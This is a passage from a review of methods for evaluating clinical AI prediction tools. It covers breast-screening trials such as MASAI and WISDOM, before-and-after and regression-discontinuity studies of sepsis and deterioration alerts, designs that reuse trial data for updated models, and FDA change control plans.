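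Other studies have used the software for a single task. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design isolates what the software adds as an extra reader, but it does not show how screening would perform with fewer human readers.

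The results may also depend on who the remaining reader is. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that MASAI's radiologists had moderate to high experience, and that the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. A less experienced radiologist working alone might miss more cancers or rely more heavily on the AI's marks. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in the United States, there is no second reading for this kind of triage to remove.

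### Letting risk decide how often to screen

In MASAI, women had the same mammograms at the same intervals whatever their risk. The US trial WISDOM used predicted risk to decide when a woman should be screened, how often and by what method. Its model, which was not AI, combined tests for variants in nine genes, a *polygenic score* (which adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants) and a conventional statistical model that takes account of breast density.

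Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, published the results in December 2025. They randomised 28,372 women aged 40 to 74, recruited online from all 50 states. Half received advice to have a mammogram every year. The others received advice that depended on their risk:

| Category | Share of women | Who belonged to it | Advice |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | Five-year risk of at least 6%, or a high-risk gene variant | Mammogram and MRI in turn, six months apart |
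| Elevated | 8% | High risk for their age | Mammogram every year, and counselling on lowering risk |
| Average | 63% | Most other women | Mammogram every two years |
| Lowest | 27% | Aged 40 to 49 with a five-year risk below 1.3% | No screening until risk reaches 1.3% or age 50 |

The main safety outcome was cancer of stage IIB or higher. Stage IIB includes tumours larger than 5 cm that have not spread to the lymph nodes, and tumours of 2 to 5 cm that have spread to one to three nodes. Over a median of 5.1 years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group had a cancer this advanced. The risk-based group had 18 fewer of these cancers per 100,000 women per year, with a confidence interval from 40 fewer to 4 more.

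The non-inferiority margin was 50 more advanced cancers per 100,000. This seems lax, because the annual group's rate was only 48 and could have doubled without exceeding the margin. But it hardly affected the conclusion. The upper confidence limit of the rate ratio was 1.12, so risk-based screening would have met even MASAI's margin of 20%.

As in MASAI, the result does not show a reduction (P = 0.11). Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, writes on the lead university's website that the approach "can lower the chance of more advanced cancers", which goes beyond the evidence. The trial paper's methods section, apparently by mistake, treats a lower limit below zero as proof of superiority, when the upper limit has to be below zero. The results section correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant.

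Esserman and colleagues also point out that no woman in the highest-risk category had a cancer of stage IIB or higher. But only 291 women were in that category at the start. At the trial's reported rate, they would have had about 20 invasive cancers in total. If these had been as advanced as those in the annual group, about three would have reached stage IIB, and chance alone would produce none about one time in twenty.

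### Women who did not follow the schedule

WISDOM's greater problem is that the two groups had nearly the same amount of screening. If everyone had followed the advice, the annual group would have had 100 mammograms per 100 women per year and the risk-based group about 42. The recorded figures were 47 and 43. Some women advised to skip or space out their mammograms had them anyway, and many in the annual group went less than once a year. In the early years, 45% to 60% of women followed their schedule, but only 20% to 30% did later.

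Similar care in the two groups makes it harder to show a benefit but easier to show non-inferiority. If every woman had ignored the advice, cancer rates in the two groups would have differed only by chance, and risk-based screening would have looked safe.

The result still applies to a health service that offers such advice to women who are equally free to ignore it. It is much weaker evidence about a programme that stops inviting low-risk women in their forties. Even if every woman had followed the advice, passing the trial's test might not have been surprising, because *The WISDOM Study*, the team's rationale for the trial, cites a lack of clear evidence that yearly mammograms prevent more deaths than mammograms every two years.

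Risk-based screening did not reduce biopsies, the trial's other main outcome. Most biopsies are benign, and the investigators had planned for a fall of 25%. Women in the risk-based group had 1,029 biopsies and those in the annual group had 943, a rate ratio of 1.08 (interval 0.99 to 1.18). This rules out a reduction of more than about 1%, at least with adherence this poor. Women in the risk-based group had 50% more MRI scans than the annual group, and those in the highest risk category had biopsies at nearly seven times the rate of those in the lowest. Reporting may account for some of the excess, because the investigators relied on participants to report biopsies, and 76% of the risk-based group returned a follow-up survey, compared with 68% of the annual group.

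### Whether the risk model earned its place

Each year, invasive cancer occurred in 1,279 per 100,000 women in the model's highest risk category and 169 per 100,000 in the lowest. The model therefore ranked women accurately by risk, but this does not show that basing the screening schedule on that ranking benefits them. WISDOM had no group in which every woman was advised to have a mammogram every two years. That simpler schedule might have led to no more advanced cancers than the risk-based plan, without any genetic tests.

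The investigators also cannot fully compare similar women from the two groups within each risk category. Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues (2026) explain in *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* that women in the annual group had only the conventional risk assessment. Without genetic results, no one can tell which of them the full model would have placed in the highest category, so there is no matching control group for the women who received MRI scans because of their genes. The team could have made that comparison by storing saliva from the annual group and testing it after the trial.

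The risk assessment also changed during the trial. The number of common variants in the polygenic score rose from 75 to as many as 126, and the team updated each woman's risk category from yearly questionnaires. From 2018, a panel of clinicians reviewed complex and borderline cases and could recommend more frequent screening. WISDOM therefore tested a policy for managing risk, including human judgement, more than any particular model. The next phase will add AI measurements from mammograms.

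Results from a similar trial, MyPeBS, are due in 2027. It runs in six European countries with national screening programmes, whereas American screening guidelines conflict with one another. If European women follow their assigned schedules more closely than American women, MyPeBS will be a stricter test of whether low-risk women can safely have fewer mammograms.

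## Studies of deployed tools without randomisation

Hospitals usually switch a prediction tool on for everyone and evaluate it afterwards. In a *before-and-after study*, they compare patients treated before the launch with those treated after it. Other studies compare patients whose alerts staff answered quickly with those whose alerts went unanswered for longer. Either comparison can show a large benefit even if the tool has no effect.

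### How a useless tool can seem to save lives

Suppose a hospital's death rate from sepsis has been falling by one percentage point a year because care is improving. If the rate is 12% in the year before launch and 11% in the year after, the tool appears to have prevented one death in 12. Analysts can extend the earlier trend and compare the new rate with it, but they must assume the trend would have continued. A hospital may also buy a tool after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Changes over time can also hide a benefit. In SCREEN, the randomised sepsis trial that ran through the pandemic, a benefit appeared only after adjustment for ward and period.

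A tool can also lower the recorded death rate by leading staff to record milder cases, as may have happened with kidney-injury alerts. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, of whom 100 (10%) die. If doctors record 250 more patients with mild cases after the tool is launched, 5 of whom die, the death rate falls to 8.4% (105 of 1,250), even if every patient fares the same as before. Counting deaths among all admissions avoids this problem but dilutes any real effect.

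Comparing fast with slow responses removes the problem of time, because both groups come from the same months. But clinicians recognise some patients' illness more easily than others'. In this invented example, the speed of the response makes no difference to anyone's risk:

| | Alert answered promptly | Alert answered late |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear-cut cases (5% die) | 400 patients, 20 deaths | 100 patients, 5 deaths |
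| Complicated cases (15% die) | 200 patients, 30 deaths | 300 patients, 45 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 50 deaths (8.3%) | 400 patients, 50 deaths (12.5%) |

Prompt responses appear to lower the death rate by about 4 percentage points. Bias can also make prompt responses appear harmful if staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst.

### Two sepsis tools

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert used in five hospitals, in 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients.

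The analysis can adjust only for what the record contains. A doctor may hesitate over a patient with heart failure and vague confusion, who is also more likely to die for reasons other than late antibiotics. Every patient in the comparison had the tool, so even an unbiased result would show only the effect of confirming an alert promptly. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how many of these patients its doctors would have recognised just as quickly without it.

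COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis in emergency departments and sends its alerts to nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before its launch at two departments in San Diego with 1,152 in the 145 days after. The in-hospital death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers also used a statistical model of the earlier months to forecast the death rate without the tool, adjusting for season and how ill the patients were. The forecast was 11.4%, so they credit COMPOSER with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths.

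More than half of that reduction comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The observed fall was only 0.8 points, well within the range of chance. The interval also looks too narrow. With 1,152 patients, chance alone gives the death rate a margin of about 1.7 points either side, so an interval of 1.6 points either side leaves almost no room for error in the forecast.

The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Even a few extra mild cases would account for part of such a small fall in the death rate. If the extra 110 or so patients were all mild cases who survived, the death rate among the other patients after the launch was 10.5%, and the fall disappears. That assumption is extreme, because the later period ran from December to April, when more infections would be expected, and the patients' typical severity on standard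 scores did not change.

Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two sites, so an unnoticed local change there could explain the whole result. Boussina and colleagues say no other improvement project was running at the time, but they had no comparison department without the tool. They also did not study patients who were flagged but turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

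The researchers' best evidence that the tool changed care is that 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. They also report that patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses answered an alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. Using a model, they estimated that a typical 80-year-old man would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after arriving if the nurse gave that answer, and 14.5 hours after arriving if the nurse answered that she did not suspect infection. But the nurse's answer reflects how obvious the infection was, and doctors treat obvious infections sooner with or without an alert.

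### Automatic calls to rapid-response teams

A much larger before-and-after study appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health, which carried out the research with Rutgers University. The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. When a score reaches 60, the system sends a message directly to the phones of the hospital's rapid-response team, the critical-care staff who go to patients deteriorating on the wards. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the system does not send messages about patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who triggered a rapid-response call or sepsis alert in the past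 six hours.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch. Rapid-response calls occurred in 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

The raw death rates amount to a 24% fall in the odds of dying. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so some of the apparent benefit came from differences between the patients treated before and after. An 18% fall in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%. If the extra calls caused the whole reduction, the teams saved one life for roughly every four extra calls. Bedside visits seldom achieve that much, and the researchers also credit staff training, greater awareness and alerts in the medical record.

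Other changes under way in the same years could have affected deaths. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 news item from the nurse leaders' organisation AONL, mentions a sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group was still installing Epic's record system when the index went live across its hospitals in March 2024. A new record system also changes what staff write down.

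Recording matters here because the score determines which patients are included in the study. If nurses began to enter vital signs more often, more patients would briefly reach 60, and many of them would be less ill than those who reached it before. But to explain the whole fall, the high-risk group would have had to grow by about a third with patients whose risk of death was only 5%. More frequent recording may have contributed, but growth that large would be easy to see in the monthly counts.

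The study also counted only deaths in hospital. If a rapid-response visit leads a dying patient to go home or to a hospice, her death is not counted. Following every patient for 90 days and counting deaths anywhere would avoid this.

A pilot of the alerts began at the main hospital in May 2023, and three more hospitals joined later that year. For some months, hospitals with the alerts could be compared with hospitals still waiting for them, which would remove the effect of any trend they shared. But managers rather than chance decided the order, so the comparison would not rule out that the waiting hospitals were changing differently.

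### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A tool's threshold offers a better comparison. A patient who scores 60 is hardly different from one who scores 59, but only the first triggers a call. *Regression discontinuity* uses this accident. If outcomes change smoothly as the score rises, except for a jump at the threshold, the jump is the effect of the action that the threshold triggers. With R for the score, c for the threshold and Y for the outcome:

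effect at c = E[Y] just above R = c − E[Y] just below R = c

Suppose that without alerts the risk of death rises steadily from 8% at a score of 50 to 10% at 60 and 12% at 70. Alerts for patients who score 60 or more lower their risk by 2 percentage points, to 8% at 60 and 10% at 70. If patients are spread evenly over these scores, the average risk is 9% both above and below the threshold, so comparing the averages shows no benefit. Analysts instead fit one line to the patients below 60 and another to those at or above it. At 60 the first line gives a risk of 10% and the second gives 8%, which correctly shows the 2-point reduction.

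Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026) explain in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* that the method assumes patients just above and just below the threshold are alike in every respect except the action. This assumption fails if clinicians can move a score across the threshold, for example by repeating a measurement, or if some other part of care changes at the same score. Investigators can check whether age or earlier illness jumps at the threshold, whether unusually many patients fall on one side of it, and whether similar "effects" appear at scores that trigger no action. These checks can reveal a faulty comparison, but passing them doesn't prove that the comparison is sound.

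When staff do not always follow the rule, the design is called *fuzzy*. The jump in outcomes at the threshold is then like an intention-to-treat result in a randomised trial. Dividing it by the jump in the share of patients who get the action gives the effect on those whose care changed because they crossed the threshold. Cattaneo and Titiunik illustrate this with a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for clots in the lung. A result above a set threshold usually calls for a CT scan with contrast dye, which doctors feared might damage the kidneys. Patients above the threshold were on average about ten years older than those below it, but ages were much more similar close to it. Crossing the threshold changed later kidney function by −0.1 units (interval −1.2 to 1.1). For patients who had a scan because they crossed it, the estimate was −0.4, with an interval about four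 times as wide (−4.9 to 4.0). Even a very large study can give an imprecise estimate if few patients are near the threshold or if crossing it changes few decisions.

### The method applied to a deterioration score

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used the method to test alerts from the same Epic index on four wards of one hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The main analysis included the 963 of 9,938 patients whose scores were close enough to the threshold of 65. At that score, alerts lowered the share of patients with an "escalation" by 10.4 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 20.1).

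An escalation meant a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. If the joint review replaced a rapid-response call, escalations would fall even if the patient was no better off. In New Jersey, the same kind of call was part of the treatment, and a rise in calls was a sign the system worked. The interval is also so wide that the true effect could be close to zero.

Another difficulty is that the index produces a new score every 15 minutes. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score before any escalation, which correctly shows whether the patient ever crossed the threshold, but an early alert can change later scores. For example, two patients may both be heading for a score of 80 on Tuesday. One scores 64 on Monday, gets no alert and reaches 80, so she is left out of the comparison of patients near the threshold of 65. The other scores 66 on Monday,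 is treated after an alert and never scores higher, so she counts as just above the threshold. The group just above the threshold therefore includes patients who were about to become much sicker, while the group just below excludes them.

Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, calculates how large this bias can be. In one example, alerts that lower the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appear to raise it by 1 point. The usual check cannot detect the bias, because the number of patients is the same on both sides of the threshold. The example is extreme, since alerts raise later scores by half the width of the scale for half of the patients and lower them by the same amount for the rest. If treatment lowered everyone's later scores by an eighth of the scale, Hait's formula would give a bias of about 0.8 points, and the check would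 detect a jump in the number of patients at the threshold.

In that second case the bias makes a benefit look smaller than it is, so it would not explain the 10.4-point improvement. Analysts can avoid this bias by using each patient's first score and treating the design as fuzzy, provided that early and late alerts have the same effect.

A jump at 65 is weak evidence about patients who score 90, who may be too ill for a bedside review to help or may gain far more than anyone near the threshold. The estimate is most useful to a hospital considering a small change to the threshold, because that changes care only for patients near it. Whether to keep the tool at all depends on the average effect across everyone flagged, which the design does not measure.

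### When the model or threshold changes

Ordinary regression discontinuity needs a fixed model and threshold. If a hospital updates either, two patients with a predicted risk of 12% in different months may not be alike, and one may have been treated and the other not. Because the update is based on earlier patients' outcomes, those outcomes also affect who gets treated later.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues propose recalculating each patient's risk score, relative to the threshold, under every version of the tool the hospital has used. Analysts then compare treated and untreated patients who have similar scores across all these versions, and average the differences over patients near the current threshold. Hundreds of updates would produce hundreds of scores per patient, but successive versions usually differ little, so a few summary measures capture most of the variation. Updates can also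 help by providing outcomes for similar patients with and without treatment. For example, patients with a 12% risk are treated while the threshold is 10% and untreated once it has risen to 15%.

The researchers tested the method on simulated patients. In the main example, a clinic refers people to a heart-disease prevention programme that has room for 30% of them. For the first 400 patients, the clinic refers anyone whose ten-year risk is above 10%. It then resets the threshold after every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, and the threshold settles at about 18%. The outcome is whether the patient attends a preventive visit. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raises the probability of attending by 0.240 (interval 0.193 to 0.288). The true effect built into the simulation was 0.247.

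The method did less well when the model itself changed. It gave an estimate of 0.132 when the model was regularly recalibrated and 0.128 when the researchers removed race and gender from it; the true value was 0.090 in both cases. Both intervals included the true value, but both estimates were more than 40% too large. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method still had smaller errors than four standard ways of comparing treated with untreated patients, though these did not include ordinary regression discontinuity.

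The simulations also assume that patients with the same characteristics and treatment do equally well whenever they arrive, which leaves out the main problem with before-and-after studies. The patients treated at a risk of 12% all came while the threshold was low, and the untreated ones came later. If care improved in between, the untreated group would do better for that reason, and a useful referral would look less useful. Studies of most hospital tools would also need more than 3,000 patients. That number was enough for an effect of 25 percentage points on attendance, but an effect on deaths is likely to be a tenth of that or less. Regression discontinuity generally needs more patients than a randomised trial, because only those near the threshold contribute much.

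The method works only if the hospital keeps every version of the model and its threshold, along with the data used to calculate each patient's score. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues also advise delaying the first update and limiting the frequency and size of updates, to avoid fitting the model to random noise.

### When to act without a trial

Studies without randomisation are often enough to show that a tool changed what staff do. In New Jersey, the alerts went directly to the rapid-response teams, and the share of hospital stays with a rapid-response call rose by almost half. Most of that rise is hard to explain any other way. If earlier trials have shown that the action a tool prompts helps the kind of patient it flags, a hospital needs little more than this evidence and a check on workload and harm.

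Studies without randomisation are weaker evidence about deaths when no one knows how well the action prompted by the tool works. The reductions reported for TREWS, COMPOSER and the New Jersey hospitals are between 2 and 5 percentage points, and modest changes in which patients are counted could produce much of that difference. A larger study would narrow the confidence interval but leave the bias unchanged. RWJBarnabas Health has reason to keep its system running, because deaths fell and intensive care was not overwhelmed. Another hospital has reason to ask for a trial first if it would have to hire a second rapid-response team to copy that system, or if its tool leads to antibiotics, surgery or anything else that can harm patients flagged by mistake.

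A trial is easiest to run when no one relies on the tool yet. CONCERN shows that hospitals can test an early-warning score in a trial before launch. The New Jersey researchers are working on alerts for patients whose scores are rising fast but have not reached 60. They could test these alerts in a stepped-wedge trial, or randomise patients and use silent scoring for the control group.

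## What a trial says about the next version of the model

The main result of MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, came out nearly five years after the first woman enrolled. Epic replaced its sepsis model after four years. By the time a trial's results are published, a hospital is often deciding whether to install a newer version that no one has tested in a trial.

Repeating the trial for every version would be slow and expensive. But the first trial may still provide useful evidence, because a new model usually flags some of the same patients as the old one. If the investigators kept the original scans or records, they can run the new model on them and find out which patients both models flag. Drug researchers can't do the same, because they can't work out afterwards how patients would have responded to a drug they never took.

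### Reusing patients whom both models flag

Nercessian and colleagues propose a design called BRIDGE and describe it mainly for trials that randomise only flagged patients, as ScreenTrustMRI did. Suppose investigators have finished a trial of extra MRI scans for women flagged by an old model, and now want to know whether the scans help women flagged by a new model. The old trial already randomised women whom both models flag, so the investigators reuse its records for that group. It enrolled no women whom only the new model flags, so the investigators recruit and randomise them.

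The *concordance*, CR, is the share of patients flagged by the new model whom the old model also flags. The effect of the action among everyone the new model flags is then a weighted average:

effect = CR × (effect in patients both models flag) + (1 − CR) × (effect in patients only the new model flags)

If concordance is 60%, and an action prevents 10 events per 1,000 patients flagged by both models and 5 per 1,000 flagged only by the new one, it prevents 8 events per 1,000 across all patients the new model flags.

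Let N be the number of participants a trial would need without reuse. If the old trial was the same size, assigned the same share of people to the action, and used a model that flags as many people as the new one, then:

new participants needed = N × (1 − CR)

The saving shrinks if the new model flags fewer people. Suppose the old model flags 10% of the population, the new one flags 5%, and both flag 4%. Concordance is 80%, but the new model would flag only 40% of the old trial's participants. The old trial supplies 0.4N of the 0.8N patients needed from the shared group. Investigators must recruit the other 0.4N and the 0.2N whom only the new model flags, for a total of 0.6N.

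Nercessian and colleagues apply the design to their hypothetical MRI trial, whose mammogram model is called Mirai. They imagine that investigators have already completed a trial of the same size with Mirai's predecessor, ImgOnly DL. Concordance between the two models is 46.6%, which gives these numbers:

| | MRI | Control | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needed without reuse | 4,079 | 16,313 | 20,392 |
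| Reused from the old trial | 1,901 | 7,602 | 9,503 |
| Still to recruit | 2,178 | 8,711 | 10,889 |

At $1,500 a scan, this saves about $2.85 million. If the old trial were only half complete, the saving would be half as large.

The design saves much less time. Mirai flags 5% of women, and ImgOnly DL does not flag 53.4% of those, so only 2.67% of screened women belong to the group that investigators still need. To find 10,889 such women, they would have to score about 408,000, the same number as without reuse. They would then have to wait three years to measure the outcome, advanced cancer. This trial would not keep pace with the rapid development of clinical AI, although Nercessian and colleagues say that trials with data reuse can.

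The pooled result shows whether MRI helps the women Mirai flags, but not whether Mirai is better than ImgOnly DL at selecting women for MRI. If both models flag 5% of women, investigators can test this by comparing the benefit of MRI in the new recruits, whom only Mirai flags, with its benefit in the women from the old trial whom only ImgOnly DL flags.

### How often successive models agree

Nercessian and colleagues measured concordance for six pairs of models, counting the highest-scoring 5% of cases as flagged:

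| Field | Old model → new model | Main difference | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL → Mirai | New model reads all four views together and had more training data | 46.6% |
| Breast cancer | AI-Density → Mirai | Old model predicts a radiologist's rating of breast density | 2.5% |
| Heart disease | ResNet → S4-ECG | Different type of neural network | 49.6% |
| Heart disease | SEER → S4-ECG | Old model predicts long-term cardiovascular death, new one predicts events within 90 days | 14.2% |
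| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic → GRU-Full | New model adds age, sex, height and weight | 64.8% |
| Sepsis | LSTM-Full → GRU-Full | Different type of neural network | 52.3% |

Concordance was lowest between models trained to predict different things. AI-Density and Mirai had a concordance of 2.5%, which is below the 5% expected if each had selected 5% of cases at random. A trial of MRI for women with the densest breasts would therefore provide almost no data that a trial of Mirai could reuse.

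Even models with the same target differed on a third to a half of the cases they flagged. A hospital that applies an old trial's result to an updated model that differs this much is extrapolating for all the patients on whom the two models differ. Many of these patients probably score close to the threshold on both models and may respond to treatment much like the other flagged patients, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

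The sepsis figures count hourly measurements, not patients. Two models that flag the same patient an hour apart disagree on this measure, even though a trial that enrols patients at their first alert would include that patient under either model. Concordance counted by patient could therefore be higher. But if one model's alert comes many hours later, the treatment it prompts may not have the same effect.

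Data from a second old trial would help more in some fields than in others. Mirai's concordance rises only from 46.6% to 48.2% if investigators can reuse data from women whom either older model flagged. S4-ECG's concordance rises from 49.6% to 55.7%.

### When old patients can stand in for new ones

Reuse is valid only if patients with the same flags would have had the same outcomes, on average, in either trial. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for judging this. The two trials should have similar patients, measure outcomes the same way and offer the same action. Clinicians should respond to the flags the same way, and the models' input data should come from comparable equipment.

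The paper's example of a changed population is a rise in the use of tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. If tamoxifen has cut the rate of advanced cancer among high-risk women from 2.0% to 1.4% since the old trial, and MRI prevents 30% of these cancers, then MRI now prevents 4.2 per 1,000 women instead of 6. A trial that took 46.6% of its women from the earlier period would report about 5 per 1,000, which is roughly a fifth too high.

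This error is less serious than those in before-and-after studies. The reused data include control women from the same years as the women who had MRI, so a fall in cancer rates would affect both groups. As long as both trials assigned the same share of women to MRI, changes over time can distort the size of a real benefit but can't create a false one.

BRIDGE's hardest assumption to meet is that clinicians follow every recommendation. This is realistic if the trial team books the scans, but not if doctors are emailed alerts. In EAGLE, the primary-care trial of ECG flags, half of the flagged patients whose doctors received an email never had a heart ultrasound. If doctors trust the new model more, they might order more scans, and the old results would then understate its effect.

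Investigators can test for differences by recruiting new patients whom both models flag and comparing them with the old ones, but they can easily miss differences that matter. With 2,000 new control women and the 7,602 old ones, the confidence interval for the difference in cancer rates would extend about 0.7 percentage points either side of the estimate, so investigators would usually miss a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

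Developers must also keep the old trial's outcomes out of the new model's training data. Otherwise the model may flag certain women in the old trial because it has learned that they developed cancer, and the reused group will have a higher rate of cancer than the women the model flags in practice.

### If the old result was partly luck

Reusing patients' results also carries over any chance error in them. Suppose MRI truly prevents 6 advanced cancers per 1,000 women, but by chance the old trial's estimate was 9 per 1,000 among the women both models flag. If the new recruits show the true effect, the pooled estimate is 0.466 × 9 + 0.534 × 6, or 7.4. A trial of a third version could reuse many of the same women and repeat the error.

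Nercessian and colleagues present their checklist as a way to keep the risk of a false positive at its intended level. Even if every assumption holds, the checklist does this only when investigators would run the second trial whatever the first one found. In practice, they are more likely to continue with a tool whose first trial succeeded. Suppose MRI does nothing, and the old trial found a benefit by chance, which happens one time in 40. The new trial, with 46.6% of its data from the old one, would then also find a benefit about one time in six.

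The problem is smaller if the action works. If MRI is as effective as Nercessian and colleagues assume, successful trials overestimate the benefit by about an eighth on average, and reuse would inflate the new trial's estimate by about 6%.

Investigators should therefore also report the newly recruited patients separately. This would also reveal a benefit confined to patients the old model had already found. If MRI prevents 12 cancers per 1,000 women flagged by both models and only 1 per 1,000 of those flagged by Mirai alone, the pooled result is still about 6 per 1,000. But the new recruits are too few to give a firm answer alone, with about a 53% chance of detecting the assumed benefit in the simulated trial, compared with 80% for the pooled data. Analysts can compromise by using Bayesian methods that give earlier patients less weight than new ones, but this requires recruiting more people.

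### Raising and lowering an alert threshold

Chen and Oberst examine what investigators can learn about a new model from an earlier trial, without recruiting more participants. Where the earlier trial provides no relevant data, they calculate the best and worst possible results instead of assuming an answer.

Their main example is a hospital alert that appears when a patient's risk score exceeds a threshold. The old trial compared this alert with usual care. Suppose the threshold was a 20% risk of death and the trial gave these results for every 1,000 patients scored:

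| Predicted risk | Patients | Survivors without an alert | Survivors with an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% or more | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| 20% to 30% | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 170 | Unknown |
| Below 10% | 600 | 594 | Unknown |

Usual care produces 900 survivors, and the alert produces 914. If the hospital raises the threshold to 30%, patients with a predicted risk between 20% and 30% no longer trigger alerts. The control group shows how such patients fare without an alert, so the expected number of survivors is 70 + 76 + 170 + 594 = 910.

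Lowering the threshold to 10% adds 200 patients for whom no one in the trial received an alert. With alerts, all of them might survive or none might, so the number of survivors per 1,000 could be anywhere from 744 to 944. Even if the change added only 20 patients, the range would be 20 survivors per 1,000 wide, which is more than the 14 the original alert saved.

These limits are pessimistic, because an alert is unlikely to kill every patient whose doctor sees it. Chen and Oberst suggest that analysts could in some cases assume that alerts do no harm. The range for the lower threshold would then be 914 to 944, and the change would look safe. But the unexplained deaths at two hospitals in the first kidney-alert trial are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

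A hospital that has already changed its threshold during routine use could instead use the version of regression discontinuity designed for such changes, but it would not have the protection of random assignment.

### Clinicians' trust in the model

The calculation so far assumes that an alert has the same effect whichever model produces it. Chen and Oberst allow for clinicians who respond less to a model they distrust. They assume only that, for the same patient and the same alert, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.

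Suppose performance is the share of alerts that are correct, which rises with the threshold in this example. Raising the threshold might then make clinicians respond better to the remaining alerts, so the old result becomes a minimum. Lowering it might make them respond worse to every alert, including those for the patients at highest risk:

| Threshold | Survivors if trust does not matter | Survivors if trust may matter |
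|---|---:|---:|
| 20%, as in the trial | 914 | 914 |
| Raised to 30% | 910 | 910 to 940 |
| Lowered to 10% | 744 to 944 | 594 to 944 |

Chen and Oberst also assume that when a model raises no alert, clinicians treat the patient as they would without the model. Investigators can check this by comparing patients without alerts in the tool group with control patients who have similar scores. The check would probably have failed in the trial of serious-illness conversations in cancer clinics, where conversations became more common even with patients the model had not flagged. The assumption would also fail if clinicians took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe.

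Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in one trial, with different hospitals or groups of clinicians using each. If the models flag different kinds of patients, investigators learn the effect of alerts in more of the population, which narrows the limits for later versions. They can also test the assumption about trust by comparing outcomes among patients for whom both models give the same output. If these patients do worse with the better-performing model, the assumption is false. Even if they don't, it may still be wrong for models outside the trial.

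Each model tested should be one that clinicians might use. A model that raised an alert for everyone would let a trial test alerts on every type of patient, but clinicians would soon ignore it, and the trial would provide little information about a useful model.

A simulation shows what such a trial could achieve. Patients belong to four equally large groups, A to D, whose chances of developing a disease are 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. An alert raises survival by about 10 percentage points in group A, whom clinicians are already watching, and by about 50 points in the others. The trial has a control group and tests two models. The limits below follow from the simulation's settings, before any allowance for chance:

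| Groups that trigger alerts | In the trial? | Accuracy | True survival | Limits from the trial |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Yes | – | 30% | – |
| B | Yes | 42.5% | 44% | – |
| C and D | Yes | 37.5% | 57% | – |
| B, C and D | No | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| A and B | No | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

The trial data are enough to reject the model that alerts for groups A and B, even though it is the more accurate of the two new models and no group of clinicians had used either. Its best possible result is worse than the other model's worst possible result.

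The contrast is so clear because the simulated alerts have very large effects. In actual trials, hospital tools have changed survival by at most a few percentage points across all patients scored. With effects that small, limits as wide as these would rarely be enough to choose between models. Investigators could still use them to decide which patients to recruit for a BRIDGE trial, which would be those for whom the new model raises alerts and no earlier model did.

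### What US regulators require of an update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many prediction tools as medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply again to make a significant change to one. However, it can submit a *predetermined change control plan* for the FDA to review with the original application, and then make the planned changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

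The FDA's current non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The 2024 edition gives examples of suitable changes, such as retraining a model on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically or adapts separately to each hospital's patients.

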